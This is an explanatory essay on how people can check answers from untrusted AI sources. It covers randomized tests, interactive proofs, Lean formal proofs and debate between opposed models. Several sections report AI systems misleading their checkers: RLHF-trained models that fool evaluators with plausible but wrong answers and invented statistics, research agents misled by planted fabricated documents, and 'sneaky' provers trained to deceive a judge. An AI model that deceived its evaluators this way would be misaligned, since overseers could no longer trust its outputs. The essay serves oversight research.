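In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. Selecting work people approve of risks also selecting work that fools them, which is the concern the LessWrong commenter raised about Leike's plan.

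Wen and colleagues compared small language models before and after such training, using 250 reading questions and 250 programming problems. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers, and could see the source passage and the model's argument. For the programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. The researchers trained one version of the reading model on ratings of similar answers and another on general preferences from a website where people compare chatbots.

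| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Evaluators' overall error rate before | Evaluators' overall error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

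The models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators approved their answers more often, mostly because they accepted more wrong ones. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Evaluators also kept up their effort, spending slightly longer on the later programs and writing slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues had no group that answered the reading questions without the model's argument, but random guessing gives a minimum baseline. With two possible answers, a guess would be wrong half the time. After the first kind of training, evaluators who had access to the passage did worse than guessing, with an error rate of 58.5%. The time limit probably contributed to this. A typical passage was nearly 4,000 words long, which takes most adults about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had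 to rely heavily on the argument.

The programming task shows how the models came to mislead people. In a pilot study, evaluators usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators thought of, although the model had no access to those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. Evaluators accepted the worse program and rejected the better one because it failed their first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so people depended even more on testing.

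On the reading questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. In one example it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models improved at the task, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The researchers could do this because the questions had answer keys. Their models were much smaller than current ones. Newer training methods often use automatic checks where available, but developers still rely on human or AI judgement for many tasks without answer keys.

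### Source passages and AI explanations

The evaluators on the reading task had the evidence they needed but too little time to use it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of supporting material helps people most when they check an AI's answers against a document. They gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. They split the participants into three equal groups. One group could consult the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third an explanation written by an AI.

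Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the groups made very different mistakes. Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted an answer, and from this it is possible to estimate how many wrong answers they caught. If *a* is the share of right answers they accepted and *w* the share of wrong answers they rejected, then

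accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3w,

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.6w − 0.3, which gives *w*. The last two columns below are estimates calculated this way.

| Material | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
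| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

People given an AI explanation worked fastest but missed most of the wrong answers. People given passages caught about twice as many wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Irons and colleagues conclude that passages are a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

The overall score would hide this problem even more if errors were rare. If people behaved the same way when only one answer in twenty was wrong, those with explanations would be about 95% accurate, compared with 90% for those with the full article, but they would still miss three errors in five. If a deceptive source placed its only lie among nineteen true answers, the group with the best score would be the most likely to believe it.

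In this experiment, Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually instructed the AI to justify the answer it received, although it sometimes pointed out errors anyway. The experiment is therefore a good test of biased explanations that people mistake for independent checks. An AI that tried to find mistakes might help people more.

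The full article seemed most useful for complicated answers, such as a study's main finding or a list of threats to an animal. On those, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance, and Irons and colleagues describe the whole comparison as exploratory. Three paragraphs may be enough to confirm a location but not a summary of the entire article.

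A deceptive source might also be able to influence which passages a reader sees. The search in this study selected paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer, so a carefully worded answer might bring up text that seemed to support a lie. The source would have much less influence over what a reader found in the full article.

People who have both AI help and the evidence use them in different orders. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked statistical claims in an article using an AI verdict, an AI chat, the data table and a charting tool. Some began with the AI and confirmed its verdict by hand, others began with the data, and some used both side by side. They used charts mainly to check the AI's conclusions. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show which order gives the most accurate results.

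### When the outside evidence is false too

A checker who consults outside evidence can still be misled if someone has tampered with that evidence. Experiments on this have mostly tested AI agents that search for information on a person's behalf. In these experiments, the agent is the checker and the misleading document is the source.

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 language models 60 made-up cases in which a search had returned a misleading document. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for its user. Without help, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. Schlichtkrull then added a fact-check, a warning about the document's source, or both. GPT-4.1 passed on 90% of the documents without help, 45% with a fact-check, 25% with a source warning and 6.7% with both. With both, no model passed on more than about a third.

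The agents in that test received a finished fact-check. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to find their own evidence. These agents plan their research, run many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, Zhu and colleagues chose a false conclusion, generated documents that supported it and placed them among the agents' search results. They then counted how many reports endorsed the false conclusion.

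Without any fabricated documents, none of the reports made the false claim being tested. This baseline covers only that claim, not the accuracy of the whole report. A single fabricated document raised the rate to 54.7%, averaged over two research systems, each run on three models. Adding more fabricated documents made little difference, and the rate never went above 61%.

The agents were easier to mislead when a document looked scholarly. Papers misled them 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts making the same claim. Timing mattered even more, with documents misleading the agents in 40.5% of cases when they appeared at the start of the research and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a false claim early has more chances to find something that contradicts it.

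These results are surprising because Zhu and colleagues had kept a document only if five AI models with access to a search engine all judged it misleading when asked about it on its own. Three of those models later ran the research agents, but they often repeated a false document's conclusion when it was one of many sources in a longer task.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one of the research systems, using documents that looked like papers from respected institutions. One was an instruction to treat everything as unverified until another reliable source confirmed it. The other was a second agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report.

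| Defence | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Search-based check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

In the best case, the two defences together reduced the rate to 15%. These figures, like Schlichtkrull's, include only falsehoods that got through, so they don't show how many true conclusions the defences also removed.

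For the weakest of the three models, using both defences left 62% of reports wrong, slightly more than with either defence alone. Zhu and colleagues think this may be because the second agent searched the same collection of documents as the first. It could find the fabricated paper again and take it as confirmation.

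## Random tests and formal proofs that need no trust in the source

For some claims, a checker can run a test using random numbers that the source couldn't have predicted, or ask for a proof that a computer can check step by step. Either way, she can limit her chance of accepting a falsehood without relying on outside evidence that somebody could have tampered with or guessing how likely the source is to lie.

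### Checking a multiplication with coin tosses

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To find one entry of the product AB, a person multiplies each number in a row of A by the matching number in a column of B and adds up the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the whole product takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ altogether, which is a billion when n is 1,000.

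Suppose a source claims that C is the product of A and B. Freivalds' test works as follows:

1. The source hands over C.
2. The checker tosses a coin for each column, which gives her a random list r of n zeros and ones.
3. She multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result.
4. She multiplies C by r.
5. If the lists from steps 3 and 4 differ anywhere, she rejects C.

She never calculates AB. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so each test takes about 3 million and 20 tests take about 60 million. Strassen's method, a faster way to multiply matrices, would still need about 280 million to find the product without the source.

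Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the source claims it is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If the coin flips give r = (1, 1), the checker computes A(Br) = (41, 93) and Cr = (41, 94), so she rejects C. If they give r = (1, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by 0 and she misses the error.

A wrong product of any size fails each test at least half the time. To see why, suppose the checker tosses the coin for a wrong entry's column last. If the two lists would agree in that entry's row when the coin gives 0, they must disagree when it gives 1, because the sum then includes the wrong entry. At least one of the two results therefore exposes the error. A wrong product has at most a 1/2²⁰ chance of passing 20 separate tests, less than one in a million. A correct product always passes if the checker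 calculates exactly.

Spot checks are much weaker here. Recalculating one entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so 60 million multiplications are enough to check 60,000 of the million entries. If only one entry were wrong, the checker would find it 6% of the time. Freivalds' test does better because it combines all the entries in each row into one sum, so the source can't hide an error in an unchecked entry.

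### Why the source has to commit itself first

The order of the first two steps is essential. If the source in the small example knew that r would be (1, 1), it could change the second row from (43, 50) to (42, 51). Both rows add up to 93, so the false product would pass the test.

Using more tests doesn't help if the source knows all of them in advance. With 20 known lists and 1,000 columns, the source can cheat by changing a row so that the changes cancel out in all 20 sums. This means solving 20 equations with 1,000 unknowns, which have a vast number of solutions. A wrong product that would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing if the source hadn't known the 20 lists would then pass every time. The checker also has to choose new random lists for the next product if the source has seen the old ones.

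### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' test, the source only gives an answer. In an interactive proof, which computer scientists began to study in the mid-1980s, the checker also asks the source questions that depend on her random choices.

In a well-known example, a source can prove that two networks of points and lines have the same structure by showing which points correspond, but no one knows a general way to write a short proof that two networks differ. To test a claim that they differ, the checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, randomly renames its points and asks the source which network it came from. A powerful enough source can always tell if the networks differ. But if they have the same structure, the renamed copy matches both equally well, so the source can only guess. If the checker repeats the test 20 times, the chance of guessing right every time is less than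 one in a million.

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check sums that are too long to calculate. Suppose a conference organiser has 50 yes-or-no scheduling choices, which allow about 10¹⁵ timetables. She can write a formula that equals 1 for a timetable without clashes and 0 for any other. Its sum over all timetables is the number of timetables without clashes. If a source claims the sum is zero, it is claiming that no such timetable exists, and the definition of NP doesn't guarantee a certificate for this kind of "no" answer.

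A sum of four terms is enough to show the method. Let g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values of g add up to 16, but the source claims 18.

1. The checker asks for a formula in x that already adds up both values of y. The correct one is 4x + 6, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 16. To support its claim of 18, the source sends 6x + 6.
2. She picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives 36, while the correct one gives 26. The source is now committed to the false claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
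3. She asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The correct answer is 10y + 8, but the source needs values that add up to 36, so it sends 20y + 8.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 3. The false formula gives 68. She calculates g(5, 3) herself, gets 38 and rejects the claim.

After one lie, the source must keep lying until it makes a false claim that the checker can test alone. It avoids detection only if she picks a number at which the false and correct formulas agree, which here means 0. In general, two different formulas of degree d agree at no more than d numbers. If there are n variables and she picks at random from p numbers, the chance that a lie goes undetected is at most nd/p. With 50 variables, a degree of 3 and about 10¹⁸ numbers to pick from, that is less than one in a quadrillion. She examines only 50 short formulas, although the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms.

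Adi Shamir soon extended this method to every question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The checker still does little work, but an honest source may have to calculate the entire sum. Researchers therefore look for *doubly efficient* proofs, in which an honest source can also do its part in a reasonable time.

Many practical systems replace the conversation with a single message. The source generates the "random" numbers itself by running its messages through a scrambling function whose output should be unpredictable. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov constructed a program for which a dishonest source could get one such system to accept a false output, whichever scrambling function the system's designers chose. The program was contrived, but the attack shows that the protection is weaker when the source generates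 the random numbers.

### Checking claims about data

The checker has the complete matrices or formula before she starts, but claims about data usually concern cases she hasn't seen. Suppose a source sells her a model for spotting fraudulent tax returns, and she wants to know its error rate to within one percentage point. Without the source's help, she can have experts label a random sample of returns and count the model's mistakes. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the error rate to within 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 labelled returns.

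If an untrusted source can supply labels, she needs to know only about 1/0.01 = 100 of them herself. She shuffles 100 random returns whose labels she knows into 10,000 that she hasn't labelled, and asks the source to label them all. The source can't tell which labels she knows. A hundred may be too few, though, because she has to hide about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching a source that mislabels 1% of the returns. Once the source passes this check, she can use its labels to measure the model's error.

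This works only if each return has one right label and the source rarely makes honest mistakes. A source that accidentally mislabelled one return in 200 would have a 78% chance of getting at least one of the 300 wrong, so the checker should tolerate a few mismatches.

Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff gave a general theory of such checks in 2021, and one of their procedures also hides examples whose labels the checker knows. They also studied the harder claim that a model is nearly the best of its kind. A test sample can show that the model gets 10% of returns wrong, but not whether a similar model would get only 5% wrong. Proving that no shorter tour of Sweden existed was hard for the same reason.

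In their theory, the checker should accept a model only if

its error ≤ α × (the lowest error of any model in the class) + ε,

where α is at least 1 and ε is a small allowance. As before, soundness has to hold against every source, and completeness only with an honest one.

How much the source reduces the data the checker needs depends on the class of models. The flexibility of a class is measured by d, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. Learning without help takes data roughly in proportion to d. Goldwasser, Rothblum and their co-authors found a class for which checking takes only about √d, so when d is 10,000, checking would take about a hundredth as much data as learning, again ignoring constants. But they also found a class for which checking takes almost as much data as learning. In 2023 Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer proved that √d is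 close to the best possible if the checker knows nothing about how the examples are distributed.

The checker can save much more if she knows the distribution. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) studies functions with n yes-or-no inputs, where all combinations of inputs are equally likely. One task is to find the rule that best predicts the output, where each rule looks only at whether the number of "yes" values among particular inputs is odd or even. There are 2ⁿ such rules. The checker can estimate how well the best rule predicts without finding it. She then asks the source to name a rule and tests whether it is that good. For a fixed accuracy, the number of random examples she needs doesn't grow with n, whereas working alone she would have to ask more questions as n increased.

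They have a similar result for functions that depend on only k of the n inputs. The number of examples the checker needs is proportional to 2ᵏ and doesn't depend on n. If five of 1,000 inputs matter, 2ᵏ is 32, while there are about eight trillion possible sets of five inputs.

Gur and colleagues also show that if an honest source may use unlimited computing power, the checker needs only a fixed number of labelled examples for any class of yes-or-no functions. They think this makes the problem trivial, since no real source could do the work.

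### When a single source can't save any data

On many other tasks, a checker gains nothing from an untrusted source. Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, prove this for questions that contrast one known possibility with many others, such as whether some data are pure noise or contain a hidden pattern. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

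1. Suppose the checker can answer the question reliably with a source's help, using m examples of her own.
2. She knows what pure noise looks like, so she may be able to work out what an honest source would send her if the data were noise.
3. A dishonest source could send the same messages when the data contain a pattern, so her procedure must give the right answer even then.
4. She can therefore write the messages herself, and the procedure will still work.
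5. She now has a method that needs no source and uses m examples, so m can't be smaller than the number she needs alone.

The conclusion depends on step 2. In the tasks that Gur and colleagues solve, an honest source's answers depend on a function the checker doesn't know, so she can't write them herself. The theorem also covers only a single source, not two competing to convince her.

Caro and colleagues apply the argument mainly to quantum data. For some tasks, a checker whose quantum computer can handle only one copy of a state at a time needs far more copies than a source that can measure several together. If the two exchange only ordinary messages, the source often can't reduce the number of copies the checker needs. If they can exchange quantum states, the checker can no longer imitate the source's part, and the source can sometimes reduce the number greatly. For example, to fully describe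 an unknown state of ten quantum bits, the checker needs about a billion copies alone but only about a thousand with the source's help. The source alone would need about a million. These figures ignore constants and the required accuracy.

### What Lean checks

A source can also write a complete argument in a form that a computer can check. Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, is now the best-known system for this. A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* includes a small theorem that if x is less than 2 and |x − 2| = p, then x − p = 2 − 2p. A language model found the proof. Lean's kernel, a relatively small program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already checked or from a few axioms. A dishonest source gains nothing by making a proof persuasive, since the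 kernel only checks whether the steps follow.

The checker still has to trust several things. A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false theorem, so people re-check important proofs with separately written kernels. The source could add an axiom that makes the theorem easy to prove, or use the keyword "sorry" to skip part of the proof, since it tells Lean to accept a statement without proof. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry".

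She also has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean doesn't check whether they match what she meant. If somebody adds the condition p < 0 to the example about x, no numbers satisfy the conditions, because an absolute value is never negative. Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion, including x − p = 1,000. The organiser could make a less obvious mistake by defining a clash as two talks with the same speaker and the same starting time. A source could then correctly prove that her timetable has no clashes, even if the same speaker has one talk from 10:00 to 11:00 and a second talk at 10:30.

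Reading a theorem's formal statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the translation into Lean had to examine twelve main statements instead of 249 pages. The files used only Lean's three standard axioms, and anyone could re-check them with a separate program, Comparator. But understanding a statement may require following its definitions through many other files, and a deceptive source has good reason to hide a change there.

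### The proof on the page and the proof in the file

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Its model found a proof that they don't. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the model took 88 hours to find the proof and that a second model took another 17 to translate it into Lean. Nine days after the announcement, Santibañez-Leal reported rebuilding the Lean files, rerunning the check and auditing the axioms.

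OpenAI also published a written version for mathematicians. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of it with the Lean files and found that they didn't match. In one step, the written version bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. Another step has a different bound and a substantially different argument.

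In a simpler example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof of it. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to translate this proof into Lean, it wrote a correct proof with the right factors. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, a model can pass by repairing or replacing the argument it was supposed to translate. The Lean proof then establishes the theorem but provides no evidence that the written argument is sound.

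Such a mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger bound in her own work is relying on a claim that these Lean results don't establish.

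Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs halt, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Like Turing's theorem, their argument doesn't show that any particular text is impossible to handle. An author can also make a paper easier to translate by writing more precisely.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, a much larger test of these methods. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nobody outside the company had verified the collection when it appeared, and OpenAI acknowledged that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

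A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 are a small share of the 722, but they reflect only the errors people had found, and an expert can take a long time to read a single manuscript.

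About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and OpenAI promised to add more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results, though the two figures may not count the same things. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious. He worries mainly about the majority that Lean hasn't checked.

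Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote convincing but false proofs for another 100. A quarter of its apparent successes would then be wrong, even though it wrote false proofs for fewer than 3% of the problems it couldn't solve. Knowing how many problems it attempted and what happened to the failures would help readers estimate this share. They don't need that information for a theorem with the right statement and a sound Lean proof, because such a theorem is true however often the model failed elsewhere.

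Sometimes outsiders can't check a claim because the proof is withheld. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee releases it, everyone else has to judge the claim by the reputations of OpenAI and the physicists.

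### Training models to supply checkable answers

A reliable checker is also useful for training. OpenAI's early Lean system learned from each proof that Lean accepted, which helped it find proofs of harder statements. After eight rounds, it proved 41.2% of the problems in a standard test, compared with the previous record of 29.3%.

In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed checking procedure. They trained a small model to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The model can prove this by also giving the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The procedure checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

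An ordinary model got nearly every answer right but supplied no proof. After training on examples of successful proofs, it proved its answer about 60% of the time, and about 96% when the examples also included intermediate steps. The checking procedure rejects every false answer, even from a model trained to deceive it, so imperfect training leaves more answers unproven but doesn't lead anyone to accept a false one.

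This requires a sound procedure to start with. Researchers use *prover–verifier games* to try to train the checker as well. In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model to judge solutions to school maths problems. They rewarded a larger model when the small one accepted its solutions, provided the solutions were correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. They then repeatedly retrained the judge on the new solutions and the larger model against the new judge. The judge became harder to fool, and people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions.

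However, people became less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. The training had made honest answers easier to check but also produced a better deceiver. The judge's resistance was a measured result, without a guarantee like Freivalds'. The judge had learned to recognise the kinds of false solution that appeared in training, and a stronger model might find others.

Later that year, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day put such games and the older theory into one framework, which they called *neural interactive proofs*. Neural networks play both the checker and the source, and training is meant to produce the behaviour that a mathematical proof would guarantee. Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions on a simple task with networks of points and lines, like the one described earlier, and, using language models, on checking computer code. To estimate soundness, a developer has to search for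 the most deceptive source she can train, and if the search misses a successful deception, the checker will look safer than it is.

Since then, much of the progress has come from letting language models write formal proofs. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as full of errors. In September Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by a group of AI agents in 11 days. Experts accepted it, and by November Anthropic said it could do the same work in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. The company says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. If these results hold up, turning a proof into a form that a computer can check will often take little work compared with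 finding it.

### When nobody can state exactly what should be true

Each of these methods needs a precise statement to test. For a matrix product, the statement is a single equation, but a statement about a model trained on data must also specify which cases it covers. A model that makes few mistakes on last year's tax returns may make many on next year's, so a valid proof of its accuracy on last year's returns doesn't establish its accuracy on next year's.

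Even careful specialists can leave gaps in a formal proof. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three software systems that their developers had proved correct and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. All of the bugs were outside the part that the developers had proved correct. They came from false assumptions about other software, errors in the statements being proved, or the tools around the proofs. These were honest mistakes, but a deceptive source that knew what a proof left out could put a flaw there on purpose.

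Some researchers hope to extend formal proofs to the safety of AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components: a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, a statement of which effects are acceptable, and a checker that confirms the AI will cause only acceptable effects. This could work well for a narrow system such as a controller for a chemical plant, where engineers already have equations for temperature and pressure. It would be much harder for an assistant that gives advice, since nobody has equations for how advice changes what people believe and do.

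A checker might also ask the AI to help write those descriptions. The AI could then hide an effect by leaving it out, and its proof would still be correct. The checker would have to find the omission by reading the description herself, because the proof would not reveal it.

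## Setting two opposed sources against each other

A second source may find an omission that the checker would miss. If the second source gains by exposing the first, the checker can leave most of the searching to them and settle only the point on which they disagree.

### Finding the step they dispute

Suppose two AI systems run the same computation of a million steps and report different results. The checker could repeat the whole computation to find out which one is wrong, but it takes far less work to compare their accounts of it:

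1. She asks each source for the state of the computation after step 500,000, meaning everything that the later steps depend on.
2. If the two states match, she looks for the dispute in the second half. If they differ, she looks in the first half.
3. She asks about the middle of that half, and keeps halving in the same way.
4. After about 20 rounds a single step remains, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The sources agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
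5. She carries out that step herself and rejects the source that got it wrong.

Suppose a computation starts with 7 and has eight steps, each of which multiplies the number by 3 and keeps the last two digits. One source says the result is 27, and the other says 97. Both give 67 after step 4. They give 03 and 33 after step 6, and 01 and 11 after step 5, so they first disagree at step 5. The checker multiplies 67 by 3, gets 201, and keeps 01, which shows that the first source is right.

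The honest source reports only correct states, so any state on which the two sources agree is correct. The dishonest source can choose which states to misreport, but it has to misreport at least one because it is defending a different result. If the checker had instead had a single source that listed all million states with one false step, testing a random step would have exposed the lie one time in a million.

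In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) trace the idea of a weak checker with competing sources to the late 1980s. They report that a commercial application now uses one such procedure to give competing agents a reason to be truthful.

The interactive proofs described earlier can also check a long computation, and they need only one source. But they require a mathematical definition of every step, and nobody has one for a step such as asking a lawyer whether a clause is fair. Bisection works with such a step as long as the lawyer answers consistently. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that no single-source method can efficiently check every computation that includes questions to an outside authority.

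### Why the sources have to be opposed

If both sources report the same false result, the checker has no dispute to trace. The method therefore assumes either that one source is honest or that each gains enough from winning to expose the other's lies. Canetti and colleagues prove their results for the first case. They think the guarantees often hold in the second too, especially if the checker gives a large reward to the source whose answer she accepts and a large penalty to one that contradicts itself.

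Suppose each source has a 20% chance of being deceptive. If the two are independent, both are deceptive only 4% of the time. If they are copies of one model, they may both be deceptive 20% of the time, and then the checker has only the rewards to keep them from cooperating.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study parties who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows enough about the subject and the parties' preferences may not need the parties to compete. For example, a buyer can assume the worst about an appliance without a certificate. If the decision-maker is less sophisticated or less informed, competition isn't generally enough to bring out the truth. Two makers of gas heaters could compete for years without either mentioning a danger that their heaters share. Competition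 is more useful when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because one party then wants to reveal what the other wants to hide.

### Choosing between two models with one experiment

Canetti and colleagues apply the idea to a researcher who must choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. She can run the models cheaply, but learning the truth about one case takes an expensive physical experiment.

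Suppose she will accept a model whose error rate is up to one percentage point above the better model's. Ignoring constants, she needs about 10,000 experiments if she works alone. With one untrusted source she needs about 100, as in the example with tax returns. With two opposed sources she needs one. She sends both the same 10,000 random cases and asks for the true answers. If their answers differ anywhere, she does the experiment for one such case and uses all the answers from the source that was right.

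The procedure relies heavily on that experiment. If the honest source has made a single mistake and the researcher happens to test that case, she will trust the liar about everything else.

A harder problem arises when both models are nearly perfect. Suppose each case consists of 40 yes-or-no features, so there are about a trillion possible cases, all equally likely. One model is wrong about 100 of them and the other about 200, and they never make the same mistake. They therefore disagree on 300 cases, and a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none of these. The sources can help the researcher draw her sample from the disagreements alone:

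1. One source states how many disagreements there are in total and in each half of the list of cases.
2. If the total is false, the number for at least one half must be false too. The other source points to that half, and they repeat the process within it.
3. After 40 rounds one case remains, and the researcher runs both models on it to see whether the claim about it is true.
4. Once she has a reliable total, she picks a random number up to 300, say 117, and asks for the 117th disagreement. She uses the same procedure to confirm that 116 come before it.
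5. She collects more disagreements in this way, gets the true answers from the sources, and settles any dispute with her one experiment.

With high probability, she ends up with a model for which

its error ≤ (1 + ε) × the better model's error,

where ε can be as small as she likes. The number of disagreements she needs is proportional to 1 + 1/ε², or about 100 for a margin of 10%. To get a comparable guarantee from a single source, she would have to learn the truth about almost every possible case.

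When some errors are worse than others, a sample of disagreements might miss one enormous error. Canetti and colleagues therefore sample a disagreement with higher probability the further apart the two predictions are. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the chosen model's average error is at most 3 + ε times that of the better model.

The researcher must be able to choose which case to test and must know how common each case is. If she lacks either, she needs at least about 1/η true answers to get within η of the better model's error, even with two sources. For example, suppose the truth matches one model exactly and a dishonest source claims it matches the other. If she can test only random cases, she can't detect the lie until she draws one on which the models differ.

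The sources may also have to do an enormous amount of work. Suppose two models each answer "yes" to only one secret case, and the truth matches one of the models. A source that knows nothing about the models beforehand may have to run them on a large share of the trillion cases to find either secret. Even a complete description of the models doesn't remove this work in general, because if it did, the sources could quickly solve problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time.

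The amount of work falls sharply if each model depends on only a few known features. It also falls if the researcher accepts a fixed error of one percentage point on top of the 10% margin. The sources then run the models on about 10,000 random cases and do only about 100 experiments.

### AI debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate between AI systems for answering questions people can't judge directly. *AI Safety via Debate* describes training that rewards the system that convinces the human judge.

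A board game shows why this could work. Suppose one system claims that White can force a win within 50 moves. The judge could never examine all the possible games, but the two systems can play one. If the claim is true, a perfect player can defend it by winning as White against any opponent. If it is false, a perfect player can refute it by stopping White from winning. The judge needs to know only the rules. In symbols, the claim is true when

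∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … the judge accepts,

which means that the first debater has a move a₁ such that, for every reply b₁, it has a further move a₂, and so on until the judge rules in its favour.

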